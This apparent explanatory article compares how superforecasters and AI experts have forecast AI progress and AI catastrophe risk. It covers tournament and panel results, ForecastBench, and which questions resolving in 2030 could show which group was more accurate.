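Over nine months, the gap between superforecasters and experts narrowed by about half, mostly because both groups moved in the same direction and superforecasters moved further. Individual answers moved both ways, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

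On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median forecast is that AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours by 2028, while the experts' median is 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters' recent shift looks like a response to such errors.

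More of the panel's superforecasters than its experts expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive (about 70%, compared with 57.5%). But the superforecasters also give a higher median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 (70%, compared with 62%). These views are consistent, because a forecaster can expect AI to be powerful, beneficial overall and occasionally deadly. These answers don't include a probability of extinction.

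The panel has come closest to repeating a tournament question on catastrophe, with the same threshold of deaths.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel's experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel's experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

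If faster progress never lowers anyone's estimate, the panel experts' overall median for 2100 must lie between 2% and 10%. Finding the exact figure would require the probability that each expert gives to each scenario, but in the panel's disputed 2025 question, experts were asked for vote shares instead. Even 10% is below the 12% from 2022, but the panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as people who work on AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried.

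The institute's summary of these forecasts gives the experts' medians but not the superforecasters'. The evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds is therefore about progress and impact, and it is unclear how much their estimates of catastrophe have changed.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters. In a survey of the panel published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many superforecasters doubted this would mean much, partly because the human score dates from 2024 and many questions concern weather, sport and financial data. Good Judgment has an interest in that point because it sells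 superforecasters' work.

In July, the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. Matching them is not quite beating them, but it happened sooner than even the superforecasters' date would suggest. AI forecasters could answer far more questions than any panel and build up a record much faster, but it is unclear whether that record would apply to extinction. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions.

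### What 2030 can settle

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. For each possible answer, the table gives the ratio of the probabilities the two groups assigned to it, which measures how strongly that answer would favour one group over the other.

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists | 1% | 9% | 9 to 1 for experts | 1.09 to 1 for superforecasters |
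| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 to 1 for experts | 1.005 to 1 for superforecasters |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity | 0.5% | 1% | 2 to 1 for experts | 1.005 to 1 for superforecasters |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 to 1 for experts | 1.003 to 1 for superforecasters |

Like survival to 2100, a peaceful 2030 would give almost no evidence about which group to believe. The question about Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, is the only one in the table that could provide useful evidence without a disaster. But it tests expectations about AI progress, and it depends on one man's opinion of what counts as general intelligence.

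Several economic questions might help more. They cover US spending on computer research and development, the share of US economic output from software and information services, and labour force participation in rich countries. Sceptics have tended to expect a long delay between advances in AI and their effects on society. If AI far exceeds expectations on tests while these figures stay near their old trends, the sceptics will have been right about the delay. Large changes in these figures would weaken one of their main reasons for expecting society to have time to respond.

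The climate questions cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, direct air capture and the share of electricity from solar and wind. The outcomes will show whether forecasters were wrong about how fast physical industries change or only about when the change starts. Carbon capture could still grow quickly after a slow start. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, so the result can show whether they were right but not which group was more accurate.

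The institute can also use the 2030 results to test how long forecasting skill lasts. It plans to compare accuracy over the first few years with accuracy over five to eight years, and to check whether people who do well over the longer period hold different views on existential risk. If the best forecasters of 2024 are no better than average on the 2030 questions, there will be little reason to trust their judgement about 2100. Their estimates will deserve more weight if they are still ahead, although eight years is only about a tenth of the period those estimates cover.
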